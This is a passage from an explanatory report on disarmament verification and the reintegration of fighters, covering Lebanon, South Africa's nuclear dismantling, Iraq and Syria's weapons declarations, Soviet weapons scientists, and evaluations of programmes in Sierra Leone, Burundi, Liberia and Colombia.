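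Lebanon's government agrees that only the state should have weapons, but wants Israel to commit to withdrawing. CSIS's *Beyond the Rome Talks* lists the government's aims as an overall timetable for withdrawal, faster progress on new zones and efficient verification. The government argues that continuing Israeli attacks undermine its efforts. It also fears a civil war, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *First Test of US-Backed ‘Pilot Zones’ in South Lebanon Lays Bare Difficulties* (2026) cites a warning that disarming Hezbollah by force could, at worst, cause one.

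Hezbollah rejects the framework. In a speech on 11 November, reported in Al-Manar's *Sheikh Qassem*, its leader, Naim Qassem, ruled out any disarmament under occupation but said the group would discuss its weapons after Israel withdrew and foreign "guardianship" ended. Libnanews' *Kassem* notes that he gave no test for when guardianship would be over, so Hezbollah could keep its weapons indefinitely while claiming to be open to talks. Qassem prefers the 2024 ceasefire, although it also reserves weapons for the state's forces.

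The three also disagree about who should verify. *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament, sources say* (Cornwell and Gebeily, 2026) reports that in August Israel and Lebanon had agreed on a shortlist of Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Indonesia. Yeni Safak's *Israel wants private firms to monitor south Lebanon, Haaretz says* (2026) reports that by early December Israel wanted private security companies instead, and opposed both an international force and a UN mission. It also reports that Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, insists that any force have the Security Council's authorisation. Qassem said in Al-Ahed's *Sheikh Qassem* (2026) that Hezbollah would treat any force outside the UN's existing framework as an occupier. Salam and Hezbollah could therefore both accept monitors with a UN mandate, but Israel apparently would not. The existing UN force's mandate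 expires on 31 December.

The Israeli and Lebanese governments could start with one village and agree on a list of suspected sites. Inspectors would publish what they found at each site and name any they could not enter. Both governments would then have the same record to argue over, though it would not prove that the village was free of weapons. Magid (2026) reported in *Israeli, Lebanese military officials to meet next week* that officers from the two countries were due to meet again in the second week of December.

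## Closing a weapons programme and dealing with its know-how

Unlike soldiers searching a Lebanese village for rifles, inspectors checking a closed nuclear programme can estimate how much they should find, because the amount of uranium that enters a plant limits how much bomb material can come out. Other parts of a weapons programme are harder to close for good. A machine tool that shaped bomb parts can also make car parts, so governments often convert factories instead of demolishing them. Experts still know how to make the weapons after they hand in their drawings.

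### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. By late 1989 it had six finished devices and parts of a seventh. In each, a gun would fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and high enrichment raises that share to a level that can sustain an explosion.

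The South African government had built its nuclear bombs partly out of fear of Soviet and Cuban forces in southern Africa. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled them, explains that the bombs became unnecessary once that threat receded, and might even have become a liability. Critics have long suspected that President F. W. de Klerk also wanted to keep them from a future black-majority government.

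De Klerk approved the closure in principle in November 1989. The plant that made the bomb material shut on 1 February 1990, and he gave the written order to dismantle the devices on 26 February. The committee first drew up safety and security procedures, so technicians did not take the first device apart until July. They melted down the uranium and cut up, melted or blew up the sensitive parts. A retired academic independently audited the process.

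On 10 July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars all but five countries from having nuclear weapons. The state arms company returned the last of the bomb uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September. Eleven days later South Africa agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material.

South Africa declared its enriched uranium to the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1991 without explaining what it had been for. Stumpf argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds a country only from the day it joins, so South Africa had no duty to reveal a programme it had already ended. President de Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993 and invited inspectors to see where it had operated. A week earlier, he had ordered officials to destroy the programme's papers, and they finished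 the day before his speech.

#### Checking the declaration

Inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, where the holder has everything on the list, and a complete one, where the list leaves nothing out. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American government laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall working out the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the office of the IAEA's director, Hans Blix. Weighing South Africa's uranium ingots could show that its declaration was correct, but the inspectors also had to find out whether there had once been more.

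To do this, they compared what had gone into the enrichment plant with what had come out. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. The operator declares 300 kilograms of product enriched to 90 per cent, which accounts for 270 kilograms of the uranium-235. The other 441 kilograms should be in the 99.7 tonnes of waste, at an average concentration of 0.44 per cent. If the true concentration is only 0.39 per cent, about 50 kilograms of uranium-235 is missing, roughly enough for one crude bomb. A small error in measuring the waste can therefore hide a loss of that size or create a false alarm.

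South Africa's uranium figures did not balance at first. Stumpf reports that the waste filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did, but nobody had measured it accurately because it was worth so little. The plant had also lost uranium in chemical reactions, including one in August 1979 that shut the plant down for eight months.

The inspectors used hand calculators to reconstruct 15 years of operations from the plant's detailed records, which its staff had kept in breach of their own rules. Forensic laboratories in several countries dated samples of the paper and ink to check for forgery. In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount South Africa had declared matched what the plant could have produced.

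A smaller team examined the weapons themselves. It compared numbers on the surviving components with logbooks that recorded how workers had built each device, and the numbers matched. But nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device, or how much natural and depleted uranium the experiments had used.

The agency counted an item as destroyed if nobody could recognise its function or measure its critical dimensions, or if rebuilding it would take at least as much time and money as starting again. Workers filled two underground test shafts with sand and concrete to meet a similar standard. But South Africa was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium for civilian use, so preventing a revival of the programme depends partly on continued inspections.

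In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) draws on his work as the weapons expert on the South African visits. He thinks South Africa would be unlikely to rebuild such primitive bombs. Even with the country's cooperation, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

The programme's remaining papers could prove what South Africa had done, but they could also help someone build a bomb. After checking them, the inspectors had them trucked to the desert and burned them there. The IAEA later lost its own files on the day-to-day inspections. According to Kelley, it found some in 2008 and shredded them, so future inspectors cannot learn much from the case.

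South Africa also passed a law in 1993 that made it a crime for its citizens to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 2004 police found parts for a Libyan uranium enrichment plant at a factory near Johannesburg. Two engineers later pleaded guilty to offences connected with the work and received suspended sentences. The law let prosecutors punish the engineers but had not stopped them from offering their skills abroad.

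### Iraq's unwitnessed destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological, nuclear and long-range missile programmes and let inspectors supervise their destruction. The IAEA oversaw the nuclear part and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) oversaw the rest. Iraq declared only part of what it had. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the remainder, keeping few records and with no inspectors present.

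As a result, the inspectors could not count the wreckage and did not trust Iraq's figure for how many weapons it had started with. Iraq claimed, for example, to have made 1,550 R-400 aerial bombs and to have destroyed more than 1,000 itself. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), inspectors could not account for about 500 of these because Iraq had destroyed them so thoroughly.

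In July 1998 an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document back. If it was right, Iraq might have had 6,000 more bombs in 1991 than inspectors had assumed, and even a perfect count of the wreckage would not have shown where they were. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the later war, records that UNSCOM also could not account for some 16,000 unfilled munitions.

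Iraq's lies made the problem worse. For six years it coached its staff to support a false account of when it had destroyed its missile launchers. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq handed over a large store of documents, and UNSCOM had to withdraw some of its earlier favourable findings. Laboratories also found traces of the nerve agent VX on warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with chemical agents.

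Some of the missing weapons would still have been dangerous. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and argued that the contents would have decayed. Inspectors then recovered a dozen similar shells, and the mustard in them was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years.

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had forbidden weapons or declare it disarmed. The commission refused, because Iraq controlled most of the evidence and the Security Council had required Iraq to disclose it. The refusal was reasonable, but it meant that Iraq, which had destroyed much of the proof, might never be able to satisfy the inspectors.

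The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, claiming that it still had weapons of mass destruction. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) recounts that they found no active stockpile. American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. In the years after the invasion, American troops found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, mostly decayed remnants from before the Gulf War. Iraq's declaration was therefore incomplete, although its main claim, that it had no usable arsenal, was true.

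In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains that Iraq found it hard to disclose its weapons programmes fully because new admissions made the lifting of sanctions less likely, though continued denial did not get them lifted either. Saddam also struggled to control what his own officials did. In the last months before the war, Iraqi officials insisted that the nuclear programme was over and worked hard to prove it. Kelley therefore rejects, for that period, the argument by some analysts that Saddam deliberately kept other countries uncertain about his weapons to deter his enemies.

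The nuclear inspectors had more success in the 1990s. According to the Arms Control Association, they obtained a relatively complete picture of the programme and removed all the known material that Iraq could have used in a bomb, although they could not rule out that Iraq had hidden something. They lost some evidence because they rushed to destroy the equipment, fearing that Iraq would expel them before they finished. Kelley recalls that when inspectors later asked about a building they had blown up, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must already have known what it was.

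South Africa had also dismantled its weapons before inspectors arrived. But it still had the uranium, years of production records and some numbered parts, and its officials answered questions willingly. Iraq could have preserved similar evidence by listing serial numbers, filming the destruction and leaving the wreckage undisturbed for inspectors to examine.

### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under international inspection, originally by 2007. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, then confirmed that its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared.

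That total covers only declared weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility. Egypt and North Korea have never joined the convention, and Israel has signed it but not ratified it.

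Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships carried the most dangerous of them abroad for destruction. International investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. If Syria had declared and destroyed its whole programme, it should not have been able to use sarin, but it could still have bought chlorine, which has many civilian uses. By November 2024 the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 issues it had raised with the declaration.

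President Bashar al-Assad's government fell the following month. Israel bombed what it described as chemical weapons sites, and the OPCW warned that such strikes could destroy evidence. Syria's new leaders promised to cooperate, and inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been part of the programme.

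During 2025 the inspectors visited declared and undeclared sites, took samples, collected documents and interviewed people who had worked in the programme. The new government has much less reason than Assad to hide weapons, but it cannot complete the declaration from its own knowledge. Many of the people who ran the programme have fled, and some records may have gone with them or burned in the strikes.

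### Whether know-how can be lost

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, challenges the common argument that nobody can "uninvent" a weapon. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If building weapons depends on it, the ability to build them can fade when experienced people retire without training successors.

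MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of American weapons laboratories. The designers explained that their computer models simplified what happens inside a nuclear explosion, so they needed judgement to know when to trust the results. They had acquired that judgement over years of working with older colleagues and comparing predictions with tests. Laboratories that stopped testing and training could lose it even if they kept every document.

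The two sociologists also pointed to the Soviet Union and Britain. Both began their bomb projects with detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, the Soviets from spies and the British from scientists who had worked on it, but still needed years to make their own. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they could test a bomb, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

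MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a later government could reinvent a weapon after the know-how was lost, but that this would take time, money and trial and error. They accepted that better computers and machine tools might make the work easier than it was in the 1940s, as would knowing that a bomb is possible.

An American experiment in the 1960s suggests how much easier public information makes it to design a nuclear weapon. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. In under three years they produced a plutonium design that the laboratory considered credible. However, they never built it, and when they proposed tests, the laboratory told them the likely results, whereas a real newcomer would have to carry out the tests.

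South Africa's programme provides another objection. Its engineers built six simple devices without a nuclear test, and Stumpf puts the cost at about $200 million over ten years. He concludes that a reasonably advanced industrial country could build such weapons. For a crude bomb, obtaining enriched uranium may be harder than acquiring a designer's judgement.

The best evidence that a state can lose weapons know-how comes from the United States, which stopped making a classified warhead material called Fogbank around 1989 and needed more in the 2000s. By then it had few records of the process, and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the production line, but the material it made was not good enough. They eventually discovered that the old process had relied on an impurity that modern cleaning removed. The original workers had apparently not known that the impurity mattered,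 so even a record of everything they knew would have lacked this detail. The government recovered the process after years of delay, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

Losing know-how therefore delays the rebuilding of a sophisticated weapon more than a crude one, and does little to delay a rich state determined to rebuild. Skills also take years to fade, and only do so when people stop using and teaching them. (Copied AI model weights do not fade this way.) Until those skills fade, a programme's former experts may be the quickest way for another country to acquire what they know.

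### The Soviet biological weapons scientists

This worry was strongest when the Soviet Union collapsed. It had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height, the whole programme may have employed about 60,000 people, including support staff.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. American and British teams visited some of the civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to them, so nobody outside Russia could check whether the closure was complete. Biological weapons are also harder to account for than uranium, because a laboratory can destroy its stock and grow more from a small sample.

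Meanwhile, research budgets collapsed and many scientists went months without pay. In the late 1990s, Russian biologists told *The New York Times* that Iranian visitors had offered some of them thousands of dollars a month, and that a few had gone to work in Iran. Not all of them did weapons work there, but the offers showed a real risk that weapons know-how would spread.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid tens of thousands of scientists from nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes to do civilian research, giving them another way to earn a living, as job schemes do for former fighters. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

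The best-known study of whether such grants worked is Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), which surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less willing to do so. However, the grants did not go to scientists at random, and those who sought Western partners may already have been less interested in working in those countries. What scientists said they would consider may also differ from what they would do.

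The US Government Accountability Office was more critical of a similar programme run by the Department of Energy. In 2007 it examined 97 of the programme's projects and found that more than half of the scientists paid had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at several institutes told the auditors that they no longer considered their staff a proliferation risk. Some institutes used the money to recruit and keep young scientists, many of whom were children when the Soviet Union fell.

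To spend less, a government could concentrate on the few people whose skills a buyer would most want. South Africa did this with Wouter Basson, who had run the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological programme. American and British officials feared that he would sell his knowledge to Libya, and in 1995 Nelson Mandela's government gave him a job as a military doctor to monitor him. But choosing individuals is difficult when the work depends on a team. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took years to reproduce an existing weapon, even with the instructions and experienced staff from other sites.

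If a single expert can rarely carry a whole programme abroad, individual emigrants were probably less dangerous than many people feared in the 1990s. For the same reason, grants to an entire institute can be risky. They give its scientists less reason to sell their skills, but they may also keep the old weapons team together and help it train successors, much as Kosovo's civilian corps preserved the guerrillas' command. Donors can reduce that risk by moving scientists into mixed teams with civilian colleagues and by insisting on regular access to the laboratories they fund.

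## Moving fighters into civilian life

Western grants let Soviet weapons scientists earn a civilian living in the institutes where they already worked, but most fighters have no such workplace. When they leave the camp, they may need a home, a trade, money to live on until the trade pays, and neighbours who will tolerate them.

### From discharge to civilian work

Staff at the camp check each fighter's identity and health, and ask where they want to live and what work they have done. They then issue discharge papers, explain the benefits and arrange transport. Children leave separately, with staff who try to trace their families. It helps if the commander tells his fighters publicly that his orders no longer bind them.

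Short-term support has to last until the fighter earns a living. Programmes often pay it in instalments near the fighter's new home, which gives fighters a reason to leave the camp and makes it harder for commanders to take a share. Late payments can be dangerous, as the protests by Iraq's dismissed soldiers showed in 2003. Kaplan found that services arrived late or not at all in 33 of the 149 programmes he studied.

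Programmes next choose whether to offer training, capital (cash, tools or livestock) or a mixture. Vocational training is the most common service in Kaplan's data, offered by 47 per cent of programmes, though some records are missing. It works best where employers are hiring. A programme that trains 300 carpenters in a district with work for 40 wastes most of its money. *Reintegrating Former Members of Nonstate Armed Groups* (Morel and Lulseged, 2025), a review for the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, advises fitting the help to the local economy. Where most people farm or trade for themselves, capital can matter as much as skills.

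Giving former fighters money without advice also causes problems. South Africa's 1996 demobilisation law provided for one-off payments, voluntary counselling and up to 18 months of training. Many former fighters received the payment, but Kaplan reports that no financial counselling or skills programme helped them use it.

Some fighters also need psychological care, for their own distress or for habits of violence that make civilian life difficult. About 30 per cent of the programmes in Kaplan's data offered counselling, and 28 per cent worked with the communities that fighters returned to. Neighbours may have lost relatives to the armed group and may resent seeing its members receive money.

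Programmes can lose people at each step. One in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which ran from 2002 to 2009, demobilised 102,014 people against a target of 150,000 and reintegrated 52,172 former fighters against a target of 90,000. Women are especially easy to miss. Just over a third of the programmes Kaplan studied included them as participants, and Morel and Lulseged found few studies that report results for women separately.

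### Dispersing fighters or keeping them together

A manager also has to decide whether former comrades should live and work near each other. Dispersing them makes it harder for a commander to call up his old unit. Fighters who move away from a mine or smuggling route lose easy access to the work that supported them during the war.

Former fighters can have good reasons to stay together. A former comrade may be the only person willing to lend a fighter money or tell him about a job, and scattered fighters are easier targets. In Colombia, many former FARC guerrillas stayed together after 2017 in settlements that grew out of their disarmament camps, where they could share land and protection. More than 400 former FARC members have been murdered since the 2016 peace deal.

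The danger comes mainly from ties that let former commanders keep giving orders and controlling money. If the captains of the invented mining militia run the farming cooperative, choose who gets tools and hold everyone's savings, they still command their former fighters. The governor could let friends settle in the same village but pay each person directly, put civilians on the cooperative's board and place the captains elsewhere.

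Mixed training classes might also help, although nobody has shown this for former fighters. In a Nigerian experiment that Morel and Lulseged describe, young Christian and Muslim civilian men took computer courses in mixed or single-religion classes. The courses did not change prejudice overall, but men in mixed classes discriminated less against the other group than men in single-religion classes.

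### Sierra Leone and the problem of selection

Sierra Leone's civil war ended in January 2002, after a programme had disarmed more than 70,000 people. In 2003, Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein surveyed 1,043 former fighters from both sides. Their article *Demobilization and Reintegration* (2007) compared those who had joined the internationally funded programme with those who had not. It found little evidence that participants had done better at finding work, gaining acceptance or breaking with their factions.

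In the survey, fighters from units that had abused civilians had the most trouble gaining acceptance. Wealthier and better-educated fighters found it harder to reintegrate economically and politically. Men, younger fighters and those with strong political beliefs were the most likely to keep close ties to their factions.

The comparison between participants and non-participants is weaker because fighters chose whether to join. *Reintegrating Rebels Into Civilian Life* (Gilligan, Mvukiyehe and Samii, 2013) identifies this as a common fault in studies of such programmes. Other studies had described former fighters without a comparison group.

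Selection bias arises when the people who join a programme already differ from those who stay out. Suppose a programme raises a fighter's chance of having work by 10 percentage points. Those who join are poor and would have had a 40 per cent chance without it. Those who stay out have family land or a shop, and their chance is 50 per cent. After the programme, half of each group has work, so a survey finds no difference even though the programme improved the chances of those who joined.

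The bias can also make a useless programme look effective if the most determined people join. Researchers can adjust for age, education and rank, but not for determination or family contacts if they didn't measure them.

Fighters who did not join the programme may also have benefited from it. A participant trained as a carpenter might hire a cousin who had not joined, and a visible programme might persuade everyone that the war was over. A survey that compares participants with non-participants would miss any benefit the two groups shared.

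Most of the fighters in the Sierra Leone survey had taken part in the reintegration programme, so the comparison group was small. In a hypothetical survey of 900 participants and 140 non-participants, with about half of each group employed, the margin of error on the difference in employment rates would be about 9 percentage points. Such a survey could easily fail to detect a useful gain of 5 points.

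Sierra Leone's result therefore gives no good reason to think that the programme worked, though it does not show that the programme was useless. The country has not returned to civil war, but British troops and a large UN force helped to end the fighting, so the peace cannot settle the question either.

### Burundi's delayed benefits

Gilligan and colleagues found a better comparison in Burundi, where a civil war lasted from 1993 to 2004. A World Bank programme there offered former fighters cash, counselling, education, vocational training and start-up materials. A bureaucratic failure delayed the reintegration benefits for some fighters. In the summer of 2007 the researchers surveyed people who had received their benefits and others still waiting.

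The fighters had not caused the delay, so the two groups should have differed much less in motivation than the groups in Sierra Leone did. According to *Reintegrating Rebels into Civilian Life*, the programme reduced the share of former fighters in poverty by 20 to 35 percentage points. For example, if 70 in every 100 would have been poor without the programme, 35 to 50 would be poor with it.

The extra income produced little political change. Participants were somewhat more likely to prefer civilian life to life as a fighter, but showed no greater support for the peace settlement or the government. The researchers' summary, *Reintegrating rebels into civilian life* (Good Authority, 2010), also reports no gain in social reintegration.

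Environmental Peacebuilding, a network that published a guide to the evaluation, points out that the two groups faced different local conditions and that the survey came very soon after the benefits. A good harvest in one area could make the programme look better than it was. A man who has just received goods to sell may also look less poor for a few months, even if his shop later fails. But these problems seem unlikely to explain all of such a large difference, and the comparison is much more convincing than Sierra Leone's.

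### Liberia's randomised trial

Years after Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, some former fighters were still mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations, where recruiters could find them. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) tested a programme that offered them farm training, counselling and capital inputs such as tools and supplies. A lottery decided which of the 1,123 high-risk men in the study received an offer.

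Because the offers were made at random, the men who received one should have been similar to those who did not in motivation, contacts and everything else. Some men turned the offer down, so comparing only those who accepted with everyone else would have reintroduced selection bias. The researchers could instead compare everyone who had an offer with everyone who did not, then adjust for the refusals. If men with an offer farmed three hours a week more on average, and three-quarters of them had accepted, the average gain for those who accepted would be four hours a week.

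Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who had accepted the offer worked more on farms, made more profit from farming and spent modestly less time on illicit work. Morel and Lulseged add that the programme had no significant effect on antisocial behaviour, community involvement or attitudes towards violence and democracy.

The trial coincided with a war in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, whose armed groups were looking for Liberian mercenaries. Men who had accepted the programme showed less interest in mercenary work. Those who had not received their capital inputs and expected a cash payment later instead reduced their illicit and mercenary activities the most.

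A future payment might matter more than one already made. Suppose a man earns $40 a month from his farm, and a recruiter offers him $250 to fight for three months. Staying would earn him only $120. But if the programme owes him $150 at the end of those three months, and he has to be at home to collect it, staying is worth $270. If he had received the $150 before the recruiter came, he could have kept it and gone to fight, though he would have had less reason to go if he had invested it in something that made farming pay better.

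Blattman and Annan conclude that even small changes in the returns to peaceful work can reduce the supply of mercenaries, especially if the rewards are still to come. The evidence on future payments is weaker than the rest because the lottery did not determine whose supplies failed to arrive. Men still waiting for money also had a particular reason to tell interviewers what they thought the programme wanted to hear. Interest in mercenary work is only a rough guide to who would actually go.

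The evidence that capital matters is also indirect, because the trial did not randomly assign any men to training alone. Even so, Blattman and Annan judged that training without capital had little effect.

### What is known about income

The evidence is strongest for income, which the programmes in Burundi and Liberia both raised. Both combined training with some form of capital, so their results give little support to training courses on their own.

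Morel and Lulseged report that cash, equipment and temporary paid work have raised employment and long-term earnings among people other than former fighters in poor or fragile countries. They could not say which gives the best value for former fighters. Finding out would take very large trials, because the difference in effect between two useful programmes is likely to be smaller than the difference between a programme and none.

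The results may not carry over to richer countries. A package of tools that helps a Liberian farmer may mean little to a fighter in Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces who already has a government salary. Most of the research comes from low-income countries, often in sub-Saharan Africa, and from wars with less deeply rooted religious, ethnic or political divisions.

### What is known about social acceptance

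Higher income has not reliably brought acceptance, and some attempts to help communities have backfired. After the war in Aceh, a programme gave villages grants to help people who had suffered in it. An evaluation found that people in participating villages became less accepting of former fighters. The researchers suggested that fighters might have taken money meant for civilians, that the small benefits frustrated people, or that the programme had made villagers more confident in resisting fighters' demands. Lower acceptance would be a good sign if villagers were refusing extortion. The evaluation was not randomised, so villages that joined may also have differed from the others.

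Trusted local figures may help communities accept former fighters. In a randomised trial in north-eastern Nigeria, people heard recorded messages from religious leaders who supported the return of former Boko Haram members. Listeners became more willing to accept them and more likely to think that their neighbours would too. This is promising for a cheap intervention, but people who tell an interviewer that a former fighter may return might still be unwilling to hire one.

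Public reconciliation has more serious risks. In Sierra Leone, about a decade after the war, organisers held village forums where victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. A randomised study of the forums across 200 villages found more forgiveness, stronger social networks and larger contributions to shared projects, but also more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. A non-randomised study of Rwanda's village tribunals, held after the 1994 genocide, also found higher rates of depression and post-traumatic stress among people who took part.

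Morel and Lulseged want new versions of these programmes that treat trauma and also bring people together. Until someone has tested one, it is hard to defend making victims or former fighters speak in public as a condition of receiving help.

### What is known about renewed violence

The usual reason for funding these programmes is to prevent another war, but that is the benefit with the weakest evidence. Kaplan cites two studies with opposite findings. In Tajikistan, demobilisation may have kept fighters from remobilising while making the country less democratic. In Afghanistan, it may have contributed to the Taliban's return. Neither study can show what would have happened without a programme.

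A single study cannot easily show whether a programme keeps former fighters from returning to war, because few return in any given year. In a trial with 500 people in the programme and 500 outside it, 10 people inside and 20 outside might take up arms again. The programme would appear to have halved the risk, but a difference of ten people could be chance. A trial large enough to settle the question might need more fighters than the armed group ever had. It would also miss the effect of one commander who recruits hundreds of people.

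Researchers often measure crime, illicit work or the reasons people give for returning to armed groups. In surveys in Liberia and Colombia, former fighters named poverty, unemployment, rejection and fears for their safety. These answers suggest what a programme should address, though people may not predict their own behaviour well.

The most encouraging result on violence comes from a different Liberian trial, which Christopher Blattman and other researchers ran with 999 poor young men in Monrovia who were involved in crime or at high risk of it. Some had fought in the civil war. The trial tested eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead to harmful behaviour, with and without a $200 cash grant. Ten years later, the men who had received both were still committing less crime and violence than those who had received neither.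 This is good evidence that therapy combined with cash can change behaviour for years. It is weaker evidence about former fighters in general, because only some of the men had fought and the trial studied street crime in a city at peace rather than a return to war.

Radio messages can also affect active fighters. In central Africa, broadcasts urging members of the Lord's Resistance Army to defect increased defections and reduced killings. But looting also rose, which a count of defectors alone would not have shown.

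### What a programme manager can justify

Morel and Lulseged conclude that the causal evidence is too limited for strong policy recommendations, but a manager still has to decide what to offer. For the mining militia, the governor could justify spending on discharge papers, prompt living allowances and a short course combined with tools or cash. He could describe this to donors as a good way to raise incomes and a plausible way to make recruitment harder, but he could not promise that it would prevent another war.

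A program for 1,000 fighters could give each one $300 in tools at the start, followed by two $100 payments, one after six months and one after a year. It would need to set aside the $200,000 for the later payments before anyone enrolled, because broken promises would give the fighters a shared grievance. Fighters should be able to collect the money from a civilian office without their captain's approval, and should still get it if they move for work.

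The governor could reasonably offer therapy to fighters with a record of violence, as a small pilot alongside the cash. He could also ask respected local people to support the fighters' return, and keep money for villagers in a separate fund with published rules. He should test any public message with a small audience first, because a radio programme in eastern Congo that encouraged listeners to see other groups' points of view made them less tolerant.

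If there are only enough trainers for 500 people at a time, a lottery could decide who starts in March and who starts in September. Everyone would receive the living allowance in the meantime. Surveying both groups in August would give the governor a fairer comparison than Sierra Leone's without denying anyone the programme. It could not show whether the gains last, since the comparison ends when the second group starts. He should leave the militia's 20 bomb-makers out of the lottery and start them in March, because someone else might hire them during a six-month wait.

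## Preventing and detecting a return to arms

Recidivism is the return of an individual former fighter to crime or to an armed group, as when one of the militia's bomb-makers goes to work for a drug gang. If a captain calls 50 of his old soldiers back to the mine road, an organisation or part of it has returned, which is called remobilisation. Training and cash act on individuals, so they mostly reduce recidivism. To prevent remobilisation, a government also has to watch the captains, the income they used to control and neighbouring armed groups.

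A low rate of recidivism can hide a remobilisation. Suppose 30,000 fighters demobilise and 5 per cent, or 1,500, return to arms. If they are scattered across the country in ones and twos, the police can probably deal with them. If they gather in one valley under a few officers, and each trains four local teenagers, the country faces an armed group of 7,500. Recidivism can also be high without remobilisation, for example if 6,000 of the 30,000 drift separately into theft or drug dealing.

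### Colombia's paramilitaries

The United Self-Defence Forces of Colombia (AUC) were a coalition of 37 right-wing armed groups. They fought the guerrillas, often with help from soldiers and landowners, and also trafficked cocaine and massacred civilians. Between 2003 and 2006 about 31,700 people demobilised under a deal with President Álvaro Uribe's government. One unit, the Cacique Pipintá Front, was due to demobilise on 15 December 2005 but never turned up.

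Juan Carlos Garzón, a specialist at the Organization of American States (OAS), reports in *Peace Initiatives and Colombia's Armed Conflict*, edited by Arnson and Llorente, that OAS monitors had identified 22 new armed units with about 3,000 members by February 2007. Eight of these were only possible cases of rearmament. Some former fighters had regrouped as criminal gangs, and some fronts had never demobilised. Drug traffickers had also moved their own gunmen into areas that the AUC had left and the state had not yet occupied.

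The police estimated that about 13 per cent of the new groups' members, or around 300 people, had belonged to the AUC. That was less than 1 per cent of those who had demobilised. The estimate was based on members whom the security forces had captured or killed, and in early 2008 the authorities had not identified about seven in ten of the dead. But even if the true number was three times as high, fewer than 3 per cent of the demobilised had joined the new groups.

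Those few mattered because they included former mid-level commanders. The monitors found these commanders running new units of trusted men they had chosen, to keep control of extortion, stolen fuel and drug routes. According to police reports in Human Rights Watch's *Paramilitaries' Heirs* (2010), most leaders of the successor groups were mid-level AUC commanders who had never demobilised or had continued committing crimes after demobilising.

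Human Rights Watch blames much of this on how the government ran the demobilisation. Officials did not properly check who was taking part, and there is substantial evidence that the AUC's Northern Block recruited civilians to pose as fighters while a core of the group stayed active. Officials also missed the chance to question everyone thoroughly about the groups' money and contacts.

False fighters distort the statistics too. If 10,000 of the 30,000 people in the earlier example had never fought, the 1,500 who returned to arms would be 7.5 per cent of the real fighters rather than 5 per cent.

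In the Urabá region, near Panama, Freddy Rendón, who led the AUC's Elmer Cárdenas block, demobilised, but his brother Daniel took over its drug trafficking and extortion and went on protecting stolen land. Police captured Daniel in 2009, but his group continued under new leaders and became the Clan del Golfo, Colombia's largest successor group. It also survived the capture of a later leader, Dairo Úsuga, in 2021.

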